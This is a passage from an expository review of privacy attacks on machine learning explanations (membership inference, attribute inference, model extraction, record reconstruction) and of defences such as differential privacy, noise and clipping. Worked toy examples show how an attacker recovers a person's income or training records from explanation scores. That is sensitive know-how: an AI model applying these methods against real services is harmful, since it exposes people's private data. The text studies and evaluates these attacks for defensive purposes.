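| Grad-CAM++ | 6.7 | 18.0 | 5.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.0 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Occlusion | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The paper gives two values for a few of these. SmoothGrad on CIFAR-100, for example, is 6.8 in one place and 10.4 in another.

Anchors gives a rule, a set of image regions that is enough to keep the prediction the same, and ProtoDash returns whole example images, so neither is a feature importance explanation. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are variants of the gradient that drop some signals on the way back through the network. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the class score falls.

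Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are the most vulnerable. Among the feature importance methods, a gradient-based one leaks most on each dataset, but other gradient-based methods are among those that leak least. On CIFAR-10, their results range from 1.0 per cent for DeepLift to 16.1 per cent for deconvolution, whose result is only 5.8 per cent on traffic signs. Only occlusion leaked little on all three datasets.

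In these results, LIME and SmoothGrad, which both work by altering inputs, each leaked about twice as much as the plain gradient on CIFAR-10. This also conflicts with the findings of Shokri and colleagues, who found no membership signal in either method, and with Allana and colleagues, who describe perturbation-based methods as comparatively resilient.

These numbers need careful interpretation. The standard shadow-model attack, which uses members and non-members from the same source, found only 0.07 per cent of members with SmoothGrad. Using non-members from a different source raised this to 10.4 per cent. Ben Hmida and colleagues justify the change by arguing that a target's training and test data could also come from different sources. If the members and non-members in the final test came from different sources, the classifier may have learned to recognise unfamiliar kinds of image instead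 of images missing from the training data.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the attacker's shadow model. In a test where the shadow model shared no training images with the target, LIME fell from second to sixth of seven methods, and VarGrad rose to first. When the shadow model had a very different architecture, the attack on deconvolution identified no training images, while the attack on gradient × input improved from 2.4 to 3.9 per cent.

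### What "74.9 per cent more" is measured against

Ben Hmida and colleagues say that default settings leak "up to 74.9% more membership information than previously reported". They are comparing against the version of Liu and colleagues' pixel-altering attack that also tracks the loss. The two papers have seven explanation methods in common.

*DeepLeak* doesn't show how it calculated the 74.9 per cent, and its results include at least one larger difference. For Integrated Gradients on traffic signs, the new attack found 43.5 per cent of members, about 26 times the older attack's 1.7 per cent. But on CIFAR-100, the older attack found more members for five of the seven methods.

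The figure compares two attacks, so it doesn't measure how much explanations leak beyond what predictions already reveal. Liu and colleagues' attack uses both predictions and explanations, while the new one uses only explanations. The older attack's results also hardly vary by explanation method. On CIFAR-10, it found between 3.8 and 4.1 per cent of members with each of the seven. It uses the scores only to decide which pixels to alter, and many different maps are good enough for that.

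### Do sensitivity and sparsity predict the leak?

Oksuz and colleagues take a broader lesson from the audit, that properties such as sensitivity and sparsity predict leakage better than the name of the method does. Sensitivity is the most that an explanation can change when the input changes slightly:

$$S(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\ \lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $r$ is the largest change allowed. The toy lender's gradient has a sensitivity of zero because it is (0.5, −2) for everyone. In a deep network, the gradient can change sharply between two nearly identical images. A sensitive explanation therefore reflects fine detail in the model's behaviour around a record, which training on that record may have shaped.

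Sparsity is the share of scores that are at or near zero. A map that highlights 20 pixels out of 1,000 is sparser than one that spreads importance evenly, and which 20 pixels it highlights might differ between members and non-members.

The evidence linking sparsity and sensitivity to leakage is thin. Ben Hmida and colleagues name sparsity as a cause of leakage but don't define or measure it. They measure sensitivity, but report only how much it changes when they modify an explanation, not whether more sensitive methods leak more.

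In the audit, setting weak scores to zero made maps sparser and, for two gradient methods on traffic signs, also raised sensitivity by 65 and 114 per cent. If sparser, more sensitive maps leak more, the attack should have become stronger, but its success fell from over 5 per cent to under 0.1 per cent. It may have failed only because the modified maps looked unlike those it was trained on. The audit gives good evidence that a method's name predicts its leakage poorly, but not that sparsity and sensitivity predict it better.

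Overfitting didn't explain the differences either. When Ben Hmida and colleagues improved the CIFAR-100 model's test accuracy from 45 to 80 per cent, the results for six of the seven methods changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The result for Grad-CAM++ fell from 18.0 to 6.1 per cent.

### Trees, forests and neural networks

Müssener and colleagues compared both model types and explainers, using census and heart disease records. They mention SHAP, LIME and the counterfactual method DiCE in their abstract, but their experiments don't include an attack on LIME.

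The SHAP attack needs a chart for each feature that plots every training record's value and SHAP score. The attacker requests the scores for a person's record and looks for an exact match in each chart. This was highly accurate for decision trees, random forests and neural networks, because few people share exactly the same values and scores. Because the charts display the training data, the result doesn't show that one person's SHAP scores alone reveal whether their record was used in training.

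For DiCE, the researchers chose a setting that returns real training records as counterfactuals. The attacker asks for the applicant's counterfactuals, then for the counterfactuals of those, and checks whether the applicant's own record comes back. This attack was more than 60 per cent accurate in every case. The setting also makes training data easy to extract, since every reply contains some. The researchers found no way to extract whole records from SHAP.

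The type of model mattered most for individual conditional expectation (ICE) charts. These have a line for each training record, showing how its prediction would change if one feature changed. Suppose the toy lender trained its model on two borrowers, one with an income of 30 thousand and three missed payments, the other with 40 thousand and one. The first borrower's lines contain these points:

| Chart | Points on the first borrower's line |
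|---|---|
| Income | 29 points at 30 thousand, 34 points at 40 thousand |
| Missed payments | 33 points at one, 29 points at three |

Only 29 appears on both lines, so it must be the actual prediction for the borrower. It occurs at 30 thousand and at three missed payments, which reveals the whole record.

This attack recovered a large share of the records behind neural networks, few behind random forests and none behind decision trees. The trees predicted only 0 or 1, so the same value appeared many times on a line. Luo and colleagues' attacks on Shapley values also worked less well on forests and boosted trees than on neural networks.

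### When the simple model leaks more than the complex one

Naretto and Giannotti (2022), in *Evaluating the privacy exposure of interpretable global explainers*, found that decision trees made to imitate a complex model increased the exposure of its training data. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025) extended this study in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, where they ran a shadow-model attack on each complex model and on the tree that explains it. The table below gives the 2025 attack's recall (the share of training-set members it found) and precision.

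| Dataset and complex model | Recall, model → tree | Precision, model → tree |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 67% → 72% | 80% → 80% |
| Adult, neural network | 53% → 64% | 79% → 79% |
| Artificial data, random forest | 82% → 87% | 70% → 70% |
| Artificial data, neural network | 88% → 90% | 70% → 79% |
| Bank customers, random forest | 80% → 85% | 67% → 67% |
| Bank customers, neural network | 25% → 72% | 79% → 65% |

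Recall was higher for the tree in all six cases. In four of them precision stayed the same, so the attack flagged more members but also proportionally more non-members. This may or may not be a larger leak, depending on the share of tested records that were members, which the study doesn't report. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti describe testing on the whole training set plus some other records in *Privacy Risk of Global Explainers*, so members may have been a large majority. If 80 per cent of the Adult records were members, flagging records at random would also give a precision of 80 per cent. The neural network on artificial data is the clearest case of extra leakage, since both measures rose.

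A tree built by TREPAN can reveal more than the complex model it imitates because TREPAN fits the tree to an enlarged version of the original training data, labelled by that model. The tree can therefore pick up details of training records that the complex model doesn't contain. A tree fitted only to the model's predictions on unrelated records couldn't do this, though it might make an existing leak easier to exploit.

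Naretto and colleagues also attacked small trees that each explain one prediction, as LIME's linear models do. In most cases these leaked no more than the complex model. The attack combined many of these trees and improved with the number of explained records, up to about 80.

### Do better explanations leak more?

Some evidence suggests that more informative explanations leak more. Zhao and colleagues reconstructed faces better from maps for several classes than from one map, and an attacker who receives exact gradients needs many fewer queries. Oksuz and colleagues found that more varied counterfactuals help an attacker copy a model. Shokri and colleagues' explanation for why LIME and SmoothGrad resisted their attack also implies that those methods are incomplete.

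SmoothGrad produces clearer pictures than the raw gradient, but the *MEGEX* attack on CIFAR-10 did worse with it than with no explanation. Ben Hmida and colleagues also found settings for SHAP, LIME and occlusion that leaked much less with little measured loss of quality.

However, they measured quality by low sensitivity, and a blank map would score perfectly on that. They also tried a measure of faithfulness but dropped it because its values ranged from 10 to 100 for some methods and from 1,000 to 40,000 for others. Their results therefore show that an explanation can leak less and remain stable, but not that it can also remain accurate.

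Oksuz and colleagues conclude more narrowly that extra detail increases the risk when it preserves the information a particular attack uses. For example, if the logistic lender rescales every gradient to a length of 1, its gradient of (0.016, −0.064) becomes (0.24, −0.97). Rescaling removes the gradient's original size, which indicated the model's confidence and so helped with membership inference. A rival can still see that a missed payment counts four times as much as a thousand in income.

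If a lender publishes only the sign of each Shapley value, a thief can no longer calculate the applicant's income, only whether it is above or below average. But if the model uses sex as an input, the sign can still completely reveal the applicant's sex.

### Text and language models

Most of the evidence concerns tabular data and images. Of the 25 attack studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, 14 used tabular data, 11 used images, one used graphs and none used text. One study is counted twice because it used both tabular data and images.

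Attacks on explanations of text classifiers and language models are rare. The closest example is Toma and Kikuchi's attempt to infer which common words a film review contained. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes the overlap between privacy and explainability in language processing as "largely unexplored". It examines how privacy protection affects explanations rather than how to attack them.

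*AttenMIA* (2026) presents a membership inference attack on language models that uses attention signals, which reflect how strongly a model links the words in a text. Services do not normally return these internal signals to explain an answer. An explanation of a text usually shows each word beside its importance score, so anyone who steals the explanation already has the text. It is an open question whether the scores would also reveal that the text was in the training data.

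## What does differential privacy protect?

Differential privacy, applied during training, limits how much any one record can affect the model. This also limits what anyone can learn about that record from the model's predictions or explanations. Switching to another explanation method instead is an unreliable way to protect training data, because the method that leaks least depends on the attack.

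A differentially private procedure is always partly random, so a lender that trains twice on the same data gets slightly different models. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, normally far below one divided by the number of records. Smaller values of either mean stronger privacy.

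### The limit on a membership attacker

Let $S$ be all the models that would lead the acquaintance to conclude that the applicant's record was in the training data. The chance of getting such a model is the attack's true-positive rate if her record was there, and its false-positive rate if it was not. The definition therefore gives

$$\text{true-positive rate}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

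With $\varepsilon = 1$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, so an attack that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members can find at most 0.27 per cent of members, plus $\delta$. This limit holds for every attack, including future ones.

The same inequality applies to the verdict "not a member". Together, the two inequalities limit the attack's average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. The table leaves out $\delta$.

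| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible average accuracy | Most members an attack can find at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The guarantee is strong for small values of $\varepsilon$ but provides almost no protection at 8. Manna and Sett (2024) report in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* that companies often use values above 7. They point out that the limit holds even against an attacker who knows nearly all the training data, so real attacks may be much less successful than it permits.

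### Clipping and noise

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee. It changes ordinary training, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error. At each step, the trainer:

1. picks a random batch of $L$ records and computes each record's training gradient $g_i$ separately;
2. clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit $C$ to length $C$;
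3. adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise and divides by $L$;
4. uses the result to adjust the parameters.

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\max\big(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C\big)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

If the toy lender's prediction for the applicant is one point too high, her training gradient is (2, 60, 6), with a length of about 60. Clipping it to a length of 10 gives (0.33, 9.94, 0.99). This limits her influence, but dividing the clipped gradient by its first entry still reveals her record.

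With $\sigma = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in each entry, which hides the record because her 0.33 is so much smaller. The lender can still learn from the whole batch because it adds the noise only once. If 1,000 borrowers' gradients point the same way, their sum can have a length of 10,000.

### Why an explanation can add no further loss

The guarantee of differential privacy stays the same whatever someone does with a private result, as long as they don't go back to the data. This property is called post-processing. Therefore, if an explainer uses only a private model and the record it explains, the explanation causes no further loss of privacy for the people in the training data. Manna and Sett use this argument, as do Huang and colleagues.

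The argument applies to any number of queries and any combination of explanations and predictions. Even a rival who recovers every weight from the gradients learns no more about past borrowers than $\varepsilon$ allows, because DP-SGD's guarantee already covers publishing the weights.

Training a model with differential privacy doesn't protect private data that the explainer uses afterwards. Suppose a lender's model, trained this way, gives income in thousands a weight of 0.5, and the explainer uses five past borrowers as background data. Four of them earn 40 thousand on average and the fifth earns 90 thousand, so the overall average is 50 thousand. An applicant who earns 30 thousand gets an income score of 0.5 × (30 − 50) = −10. An attacker who knows this score, the weight, the applicant's income and the other four borrowers' incomes can work out the fifth borrower's income exactly, however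 privately the lender trained its model.

A larger background set would make one person's effect smaller but would still provide no privacy guarantee. LIME's bin edges have the same problem, and so do charts that plot training records. Input gradients, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline avoid it because they need no background records. SHAP can avoid it by using public records or a fixed baseline.

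### Making explanations from private background data

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, designed an explainer for lenders and others whose background data is private. It fits a linear model $\phi$ around the explained record $z$, as LIME does, but uses $m$ real background records $x$ instead of altered copies of $z$:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x}\alpha\big(\lVert x-z\rVert\big)\,\big(\phi\cdot(x-z)-f(x)\big)^2$$

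DPGD-Explain, the explainer that Toma and Kikuchi later attacked, gives a smaller weight $\alpha$ to records farther from $z$. It improves $\phi$ step by step and adds noise at each step, much as DP-SGD does. Patel and colleagues restrict $\alpha$ so that one record can change each step by at most a constant divided by $m$. A larger background set therefore needs less noise.

Each explanation uses the background data again, so the privacy losses add up. If each costs 0.01, then 1,500 explanations cost 15 by simple addition. A tighter calculation, in which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, brings this down to a little over 2 in return for a slightly larger $\delta$. The explainer also saves budget by reusing earlier answers:

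- If the new record is very close to one it has already explained, it returns the earlier explanation at no cost.
- Otherwise, it starts from the earlier explanation that seems to fit best, which usually leaves fewer steps to take. Choosing the starting point costs a little of the budget.
- Once the budget runs out, it stops using the background data. It fits new explanations to the records that users have already submitted, with labels estimated from the earlier explanations.

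Post-processing makes the last method safe for the people in the background data. But Patel and colleagues assume that the submitted records belong to the user requesting the explanation. If the records came from different customers, one customer's record would affect another's explanation, and the guarantee would not cover that.

Reuse worked well on 1.5 million census records. Only 73 of 4,500 queries needed the full 300 steps, and the average was 121. The first hundred or so queries accounted for most of the privacy budget used.

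The explanations also remained useful. On film reviews, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each explanation, an average of 3.9 of the five most important words matched LIME's. Strengthening privacy by lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplied the error, measured against the best possible linear explanation, by about six on the reviews and 22 on the census data.

Few lenders have that much data. The noise depends on $m$ times $\varepsilon$, so a lender with 10,000 background records would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.5 per explanation to get the same noise level as the census data at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

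The method may also work less well for people with unusual records. Patel and colleagues found that queries scattered across different clusters of census records used more of the privacy budget than queries from the densest cluster, probably because the explainer had fewer similar answers to reuse. They did not compare social groups, but an applicant from a small group would probably need more of the budget for an equally good explanation, or get a worse one for the same budget.

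This method cannot replace private training. One training record could in principle change the model's answers on all $m$ background records, so the explainer's privacy guarantee for the training data is only on the order of $m\varepsilon$. For the census data at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 15,000, which is too large to limit what leaks. A lender that uses the same borrowers' records for training and as background data needs both private training and this method, and the two privacy budgets add up.

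### Does private training stop the attacks?

Huang and colleagues tested private fine-tuning against their strongest attack, the likelihood-ratio test on the L1 norm of the explanation. The table shows the share of members the attack found from gradient-times-input explanations, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and the model's accuracy on new images.

| $\varepsilon$ | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
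|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private training | 9.0% | 2.3% | 96.1% | 80.1% |
| 8 | 0.40% | 0.16% | 96.6% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 0.19% | 0.12% | 96.5% | 80.9% |
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.13% | 96.2% | 77.3% |

Private training removed nearly all the leak, in some cases with little or no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose at $\varepsilon = 8$, probably because the noise reduced overfitting, but fell to 71.5 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. On house numbers, it fell from 91.6 per cent without privacy to 88.9 per cent at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 75.2 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

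At $\varepsilon = 8$, differential privacy does not guarantee the low success rate seen with this attack, since the definition would allow a better attack to find almost every member. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the limit is about 0.74 per cent of members, still four to six times what this attack found. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is about 0.27 per cent, so a better attack could improve on this one by much less.

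Liu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion when they tested DP-SGD against their pixel-altering attack. They used Grad-CAM and a CIFAR-100 classifier.

| $\varepsilon$ | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Attack's average accuracy | Model accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private training | 5.0% | 78.3% | none |
| 200,000 | 0.2% | 54.4% | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 51.1% | 29 points |
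| 100 | 0.1% | 50.6% | 35 points |

None of these values of $\varepsilon$ gives a meaningful guarantee, yet the clipping and noise still defeated this attack. They also cut the model's accuracy on new images from an already low 45 per cent to about 10 per cent.

The two studies probably disagree because their models differed in pretraining. Huang and colleagues used large models pretrained on millions of public images, so the models had little left to learn during private training. The low accuracy of Liu and colleagues' classifier suggests that it had no such pretraining. A hospital or lender that starts with a suitable public model can therefore expect a better trade-off, but the privacy guarantee will cover only the records it uses for fine-tuning.

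### The applicant and the model remain exposed

Differentially private training does not protect the record being explained. The thief who stole the applicant's letter can still compute her income from her Shapley value by using two invented applications. This works even if the noise in training changed the weight for income from 0.5 to 0.47.

Nor does private training keep the model secret. The rival lender can copy a private model with the same gradient queries as any other.

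Explanations of privately trained models also expose sensitive attributes. Allana and colleagues trained such models on four datasets and attacked their explanations to infer race, sex or age. Across 128 combinations of dataset, attribute, explanation method and $\varepsilon$, private training reduced the attack's success in 44 per cent of cases and increased it in the rest. The change never exceeded about four percentage points for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, but for LIME it ranged from a fall of 37 points to a rise of 18. Stricter values of $\varepsilon$ did not consistently reduce the attack's success.

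Allana and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides whether a record is present, so it is better suited to defending against membership inference. The people attacked in their tests were not in the training data, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The attribute being inferred was also one of the model's inputs. If private training reduced the toy lender's bonus for men from three points to 2.6, every man would still get a positive score for sex and every woman a negative one.

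The private models in these tests had learned very little, as a comparison with always giving the more common answer shows.

| Dataset | Ordinary model's accuracy | Private models' accuracy, $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 5 | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 73.7–76.1% | 75.9% |
| COMPAS | 75.8% | 63.3–65.7% | 63.5% |
| Credit | 75.1% | 37.9–69.3% | 77.9% |
| Hospital | 56.5% | 50.0–50.5% | 50.0% |

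A better-trained private model might leak a different amount, but the results show that the explanations of an almost useless model can still reveal a person's race or sex. Adding noise directly to the finished importance scores worked much better against this attack.

Local differential privacy could protect the applicant. It requires adding enough noise to each person's record before they share it that any two possible records would produce similar outputs. Post-processing doesn't weaken this guarantee, so it would cover everything the lender does with the noisy record, including explaining the decision. But the lender would be judging and explaining an altered application, which might show a very different income.

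### Do explanations of private models still make sense?

Manna and Sett compared explanations from private and ordinary versions of three image networks that sorted chest X-rays into tuberculosis, pneumonia and normal. The private versions were trained with $\varepsilon$ between 0.4 and 10. They compared explanations only for images that both versions classified the same way.

With Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, the explanations for the private and ordinary models gave opposite signs to more than 45 per cent of the pixels, when random signs would differ on about half. For the other three methods, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, Manna and Sett measured how similarly the explanations ranked the pixels that counted towards the diagnosis, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average never exceeded 0.32, although the private models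 were nearly always about as accurate as the ordinary ones.

A doctor therefore can't use a private model's explanation in place of the ordinary model's. The explanation can still be correct, because it is meant to describe the private model, which may have learned to use different parts of the image. Two ordinary networks can also differ if they start training from different random values, so privacy may not account for all of the difference.

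A better test is whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour. Allana and colleagues found that this faithfulness stayed close to its original level under private training. Liu and colleagues found the opposite at $\varepsilon = 200{,}000$, where Grad-CAM maps identified important pixels less well than a simple edge detector that ignores the model.

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if the model has learned nothing. Patel and colleagues trained private models to recognise facial expressions. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the model was 51 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent without privacy. For one face, the pixels marked as important were scattered at random. With weaker privacy, the pixels around the lips began to stand out.

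*When Explainability Meets Privacy* used local differential privacy to rewrite news articles and reviews before training language models on them. One rewriting method replaces words one at a time, another paraphrases the text with a language model, and the third adds noise to a numerical summary of the document and generates new text from the result. The researchers measured how faithful the explanations were by removing the words with the highest importance scores, or keeping only those words, and checking how the prediction changed.

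The main results are weighted averages of the models' accuracy and the explanations' faithfulness. Results under two different weightings are enough to calculate accuracy and faithfulness separately. The table gives faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over four explanation methods and five language models. The ranges cover the three rewriting methods.

| Dataset | Original text | Strongest privacy setting | Weakest privacy setting |
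|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (AG News) | 0.65 | 0.30–0.69 | 0.64–0.74 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.44 | 0.16–0.39 | 0.31–0.37 |
| Customer reviews (Trustpilot) | 0.46 | 0.24–0.40 | 0.36–0.41 |

Rewriting made explanations less faithful on both sets of reviews at every setting. On news articles, some rewritten versions gave more faithful explanations than the originals. Rewriting may preserve the topic of an article better than the tone of a short review, since many different words can show that an article is about sport.

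Some rewriting methods also improved the combined score for customer reviews, but the gain came entirely from accuracy. Much of the rewritten text also had little formal protection. The paraphrasing method used an $\varepsilon$ of at least 118 for each word or part of a word, and the document method used at least 500 for each text. At those levels, the guarantee places practically no limit on what an attacker could infer.

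## Can explanations be changed or restricted so that they leak less?

Private training limits what anyone can learn about past borrowers, but it doesn't protect the applicant's letter or the lender's model. The lender can also alter the scores before sending them, train a model whose explanations reveal less, or limit who gets an explanation and how often. Several of these measures sharply reduce the success of one particular attack, but few researchers have tested them against attackers who know about them and adapt.

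### Clipping, masking and adding noise

*DeepLeak* pairs its audit with countermeasures. Some explanation methods, such as the input gradient, have no settings to adjust, so the explainer changes the finished scores in three steps:

1. clip the scores, replacing any that lie outside fixed limits with the limit;
2. mask the weak scores, setting everything below a threshold to zero;
3. add random noise to every score.

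A saliency map might have scores of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.04. Clipping hides unusually large scores, and a limit of 0.50 changes these to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.04. Masking removes small but consistent scores, and a threshold of 0.10 then leaves 0.50, 0.30 and 0. Adding noise obscures the remaining values. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the user might see 0.46, 0.33 and 0.02.

For methods that have settings, the explainer changes those instead. For example, SHAP can divide an image into fewer, larger regions, and occlusion can cover a larger patch. In both cases, a search tries about 20 combinations, measures the leakage and explanation quality of each, and keeps one that balances the two well. The best settings varied between datasets, so an operator would have to repeat the search for each model. Multiplying by the input, for instance, made Integrated Gradients leak less on CIFAR-10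 but more on CIFAR-100.

The table shows the percentage of members the audit's attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, before and after the changes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the input gradient | 5.2 → 0.06 | 18.8 → 0 | 5.8 → 0 |
| Gradient × input | 2.4 → 0.18 | 24.7 → 0 | 46.4 → 0 |
| Deconvolution | 16.1 → 0.18 | 48.5 → 0.83 | 5.8 → 0 |
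| SHAP | 5.0 → 0 | 11.8 → 0.06 | 28.8 → 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.9 → 0.34 | 16.4 → 4.0 | 43.5 → 15.9 |

Ben Hmida and colleagues summarise the reduction as 46.5 to 95 per cent, although their individual results range from 54 to 100 per cent. Integrated Gradients still leaked a lot on traffic signs, partly because they chose settings for it that favoured stability over privacy.

Almost any change to the explanations stopped this attack. On traffic signs, it identified 5.5 per cent of members from unaltered saliency maps. Clipping alone cut that to 1.7 per cent, noise alone to 0.13 per cent, and masking alone to zero. The attack may have failed only because it was trained on unaltered explanations. An attacker who knows about the changes could apply them to a shadow model's explanations and train a new classifier on the results. The researchers do not report testing this, and they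 say their countermeasures offer no formal guarantee.

It is also somewhat unclear what the countermeasures block. Private training should weaken any real sign of membership, but with an $\varepsilon$ of 9 it only reduced the share of members found by the attack on LIME explanations of traffic signs from 21.5 to 18.5 per cent. This fits the suspicion that the attack partly detects unfamiliar kinds of image. A countermeasure could prevent that detection without protecting any member.

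The researchers claim that "utility" falls by at most 3.3 per cent. They measure this loss as a rise in sensitivity, the amount an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The figure is an average over the eight results, out of 45, in which sensitivity rose, and the largest single rise was 8.4 per cent. In the other 37, sensitivity fell or stayed the same, which the researchers count as no loss or even a gain. But they attribute much of the fall to the added noise itself, so the results don't show whether a doctor or a loan officer could still use the altered explanations.

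The tests covered only membership inference on images. Clipping and masking might do little to stop the thief from computing the applicant's income, because they leave unchanged any score that is within the clipping limits and above the masking threshold.

### Repeated answers cancel the noise

If the explainer adds fresh noise to each answer, an attacker can ask again and average the replies. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ independent answers, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of

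$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so 100 repeats cut it tenfold. Suppose the toy lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the applicant's income score of −5. A single reply will typically fall between −10 and 0, which corresponds to an income anywhere from 20 to 40 thousand. The average of 100 replies will typically fall between −5.5 and −4.5, which narrows her income to between 29 and 31 thousand.

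An acquaintance who already has an applicant's file can resubmit it as often as the lender allows, but a thief who has only one letter can't, because he would need her record to ask again. Noise is therefore better suited to protecting a stolen report than to protecting a service that anyone can query.

The lender could store its first noisy answer and return it every time, but the acquaintance could then change the income by one pound and get fresh noise on nearly the same explanation. The rival's task is even easier. The toy model's input gradient is the same for everyone, so noisy explanations for a hundred different applications reveal the weights as well as those for a hundred copies of one application. Oksuz and colleagues point out in their *SoK* that researchers often test altered explanations against a fixed attacker, although real attackers can combine noisy answers or derive their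 own explanations.

### Hiding race or sex with noise

Allana and colleagues also added noise to the scores in their attribute inference tests, drawn from either a normal distribution or the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. They chose the size of the noise at random in half of the tests and calibrated it with differential privacy formulas, using an $\varepsilon$ of 1, in the other half.

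The attack's success fell in 119 of 128 tests, or 93 per cent. The largest fall was 49 percentage points, for inferring sex from Integrated Gradients scores on the Adult data, which brought the attack close to random guessing. The falls were small on the credit data, where the attack was already weak. In the other nine tests, success rose by less than four points. Random noise worked about as well as calibrated noise.

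The calibrated noise may also provide less formal protection than an $\varepsilon$ of 1 suggests. An Adult explanation contains 81 scores, and if each has its own budget of 1, simple addition gives a total of 81 for a single explanation, which would guarantee almost no privacy.

The attack network was probably trained only on explanations without noise. The researchers report adding noise to 5,373 Adult explanations, half the number of records they had set aside for the attack, and they used the other half to train the network. A real attacker who queries the service would receive noisy explanations and could train a network on those. That network would learn which scores still carry information, so the 93 per cent figure probably overstates the protection.

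Measures of faithfulness mostly stayed close to their original values. These results seem too favorable, because an average over all the features can easily miss damage to one score, even when that score matters most to someone checking for discrimination. When sex is one of the model's inputs, an accurate score for sex reveals the person's sex, so noise that hides the person's sex must make the score inaccurate. In the toy example that adds 3 points for men, every man gets +1.2 for sex and every woman −1.8. With noise of standard deviation 3, about a third of men would get a negative score and more than a quarter of women a positive one. Their letters would be wrong about whether the lender had counted their sex for or against them.

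Allana and colleagues describe a more targeted way to add noise to image explanations, developed by Jeong and colleagues. One network generates the noise while another tries to rebuild the original photograph, so the design includes an attacker. The method doesn't change the target model, so predictions are no less accurate.

### Small changes do little against model extraction

Noise that hides one person's attribute may not stop a rival from copying the model. In their data-free attack, Yan and colleagues made small changes to the explanations, of the kind used to fool image classifiers. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this changed the attack's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10, so it is a poor defence against the attack.

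A defence's success in one setting is also little evidence that it will work in others. Oksuz and colleagues list another randomising method, XRand, which published work has tested against attackers who use explanations to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Nobody has shown that it works against membership inference, feature inference or extraction.

An organisation that needs only an overall picture can share summaries instead of individual explanations. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for parties that train a model together without pooling their records. Each party averages its explanations for each class and keeps only the most important groups of features. It then clips and rounds the scores, adds light noise, and sends the result through a protocol that combines the parties' contributions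 without exposing raw data. Wasif and colleagues report that this reduced membership inference and left the model as accurate as ordinary federated training did. A hospital could use the system to compare the features its model relies on with those that other hospitals' models rely on, but a lender couldn't use an average to explain to an applicant why it refused her loan.

### Training a model to react more evenly

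Liu and colleagues' membership attack alters the most important pixels and records how far the model's confidence falls. Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, train the model so that this fall tells the attacker less. After five ordinary passes through the training data, each training step does the following:

1. compute the input gradient and rank the pixels by it;
2. make copies of each image with the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of pixels masked;
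3. compare the model's predictions for the copies with its prediction for the original;
4. penalise the differences, along with ordinary classification errors.

The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\big(L_{\text{KL}} + \beta L_{\text{var}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties. $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prediction $Q$ for the masked copy differs from the original prediction $P$:

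$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

If masking changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. $L_{\text{var}}$ is the variance of the fall in confidence across a batch of images. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.04, while two falls of 0.4 have a variance of zero. The defence also randomly flips, rotates and crops the training images.

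The table shows the average accuracy of Liu and colleagues' attack across seven explanation methods, and how often the model classified new images correctly.

| Dataset | Attack, ordinary model | Attack, *TIER* model | Model's accuracy, ordinary → *TIER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79–87% | 58–60% | 48% → 42% |
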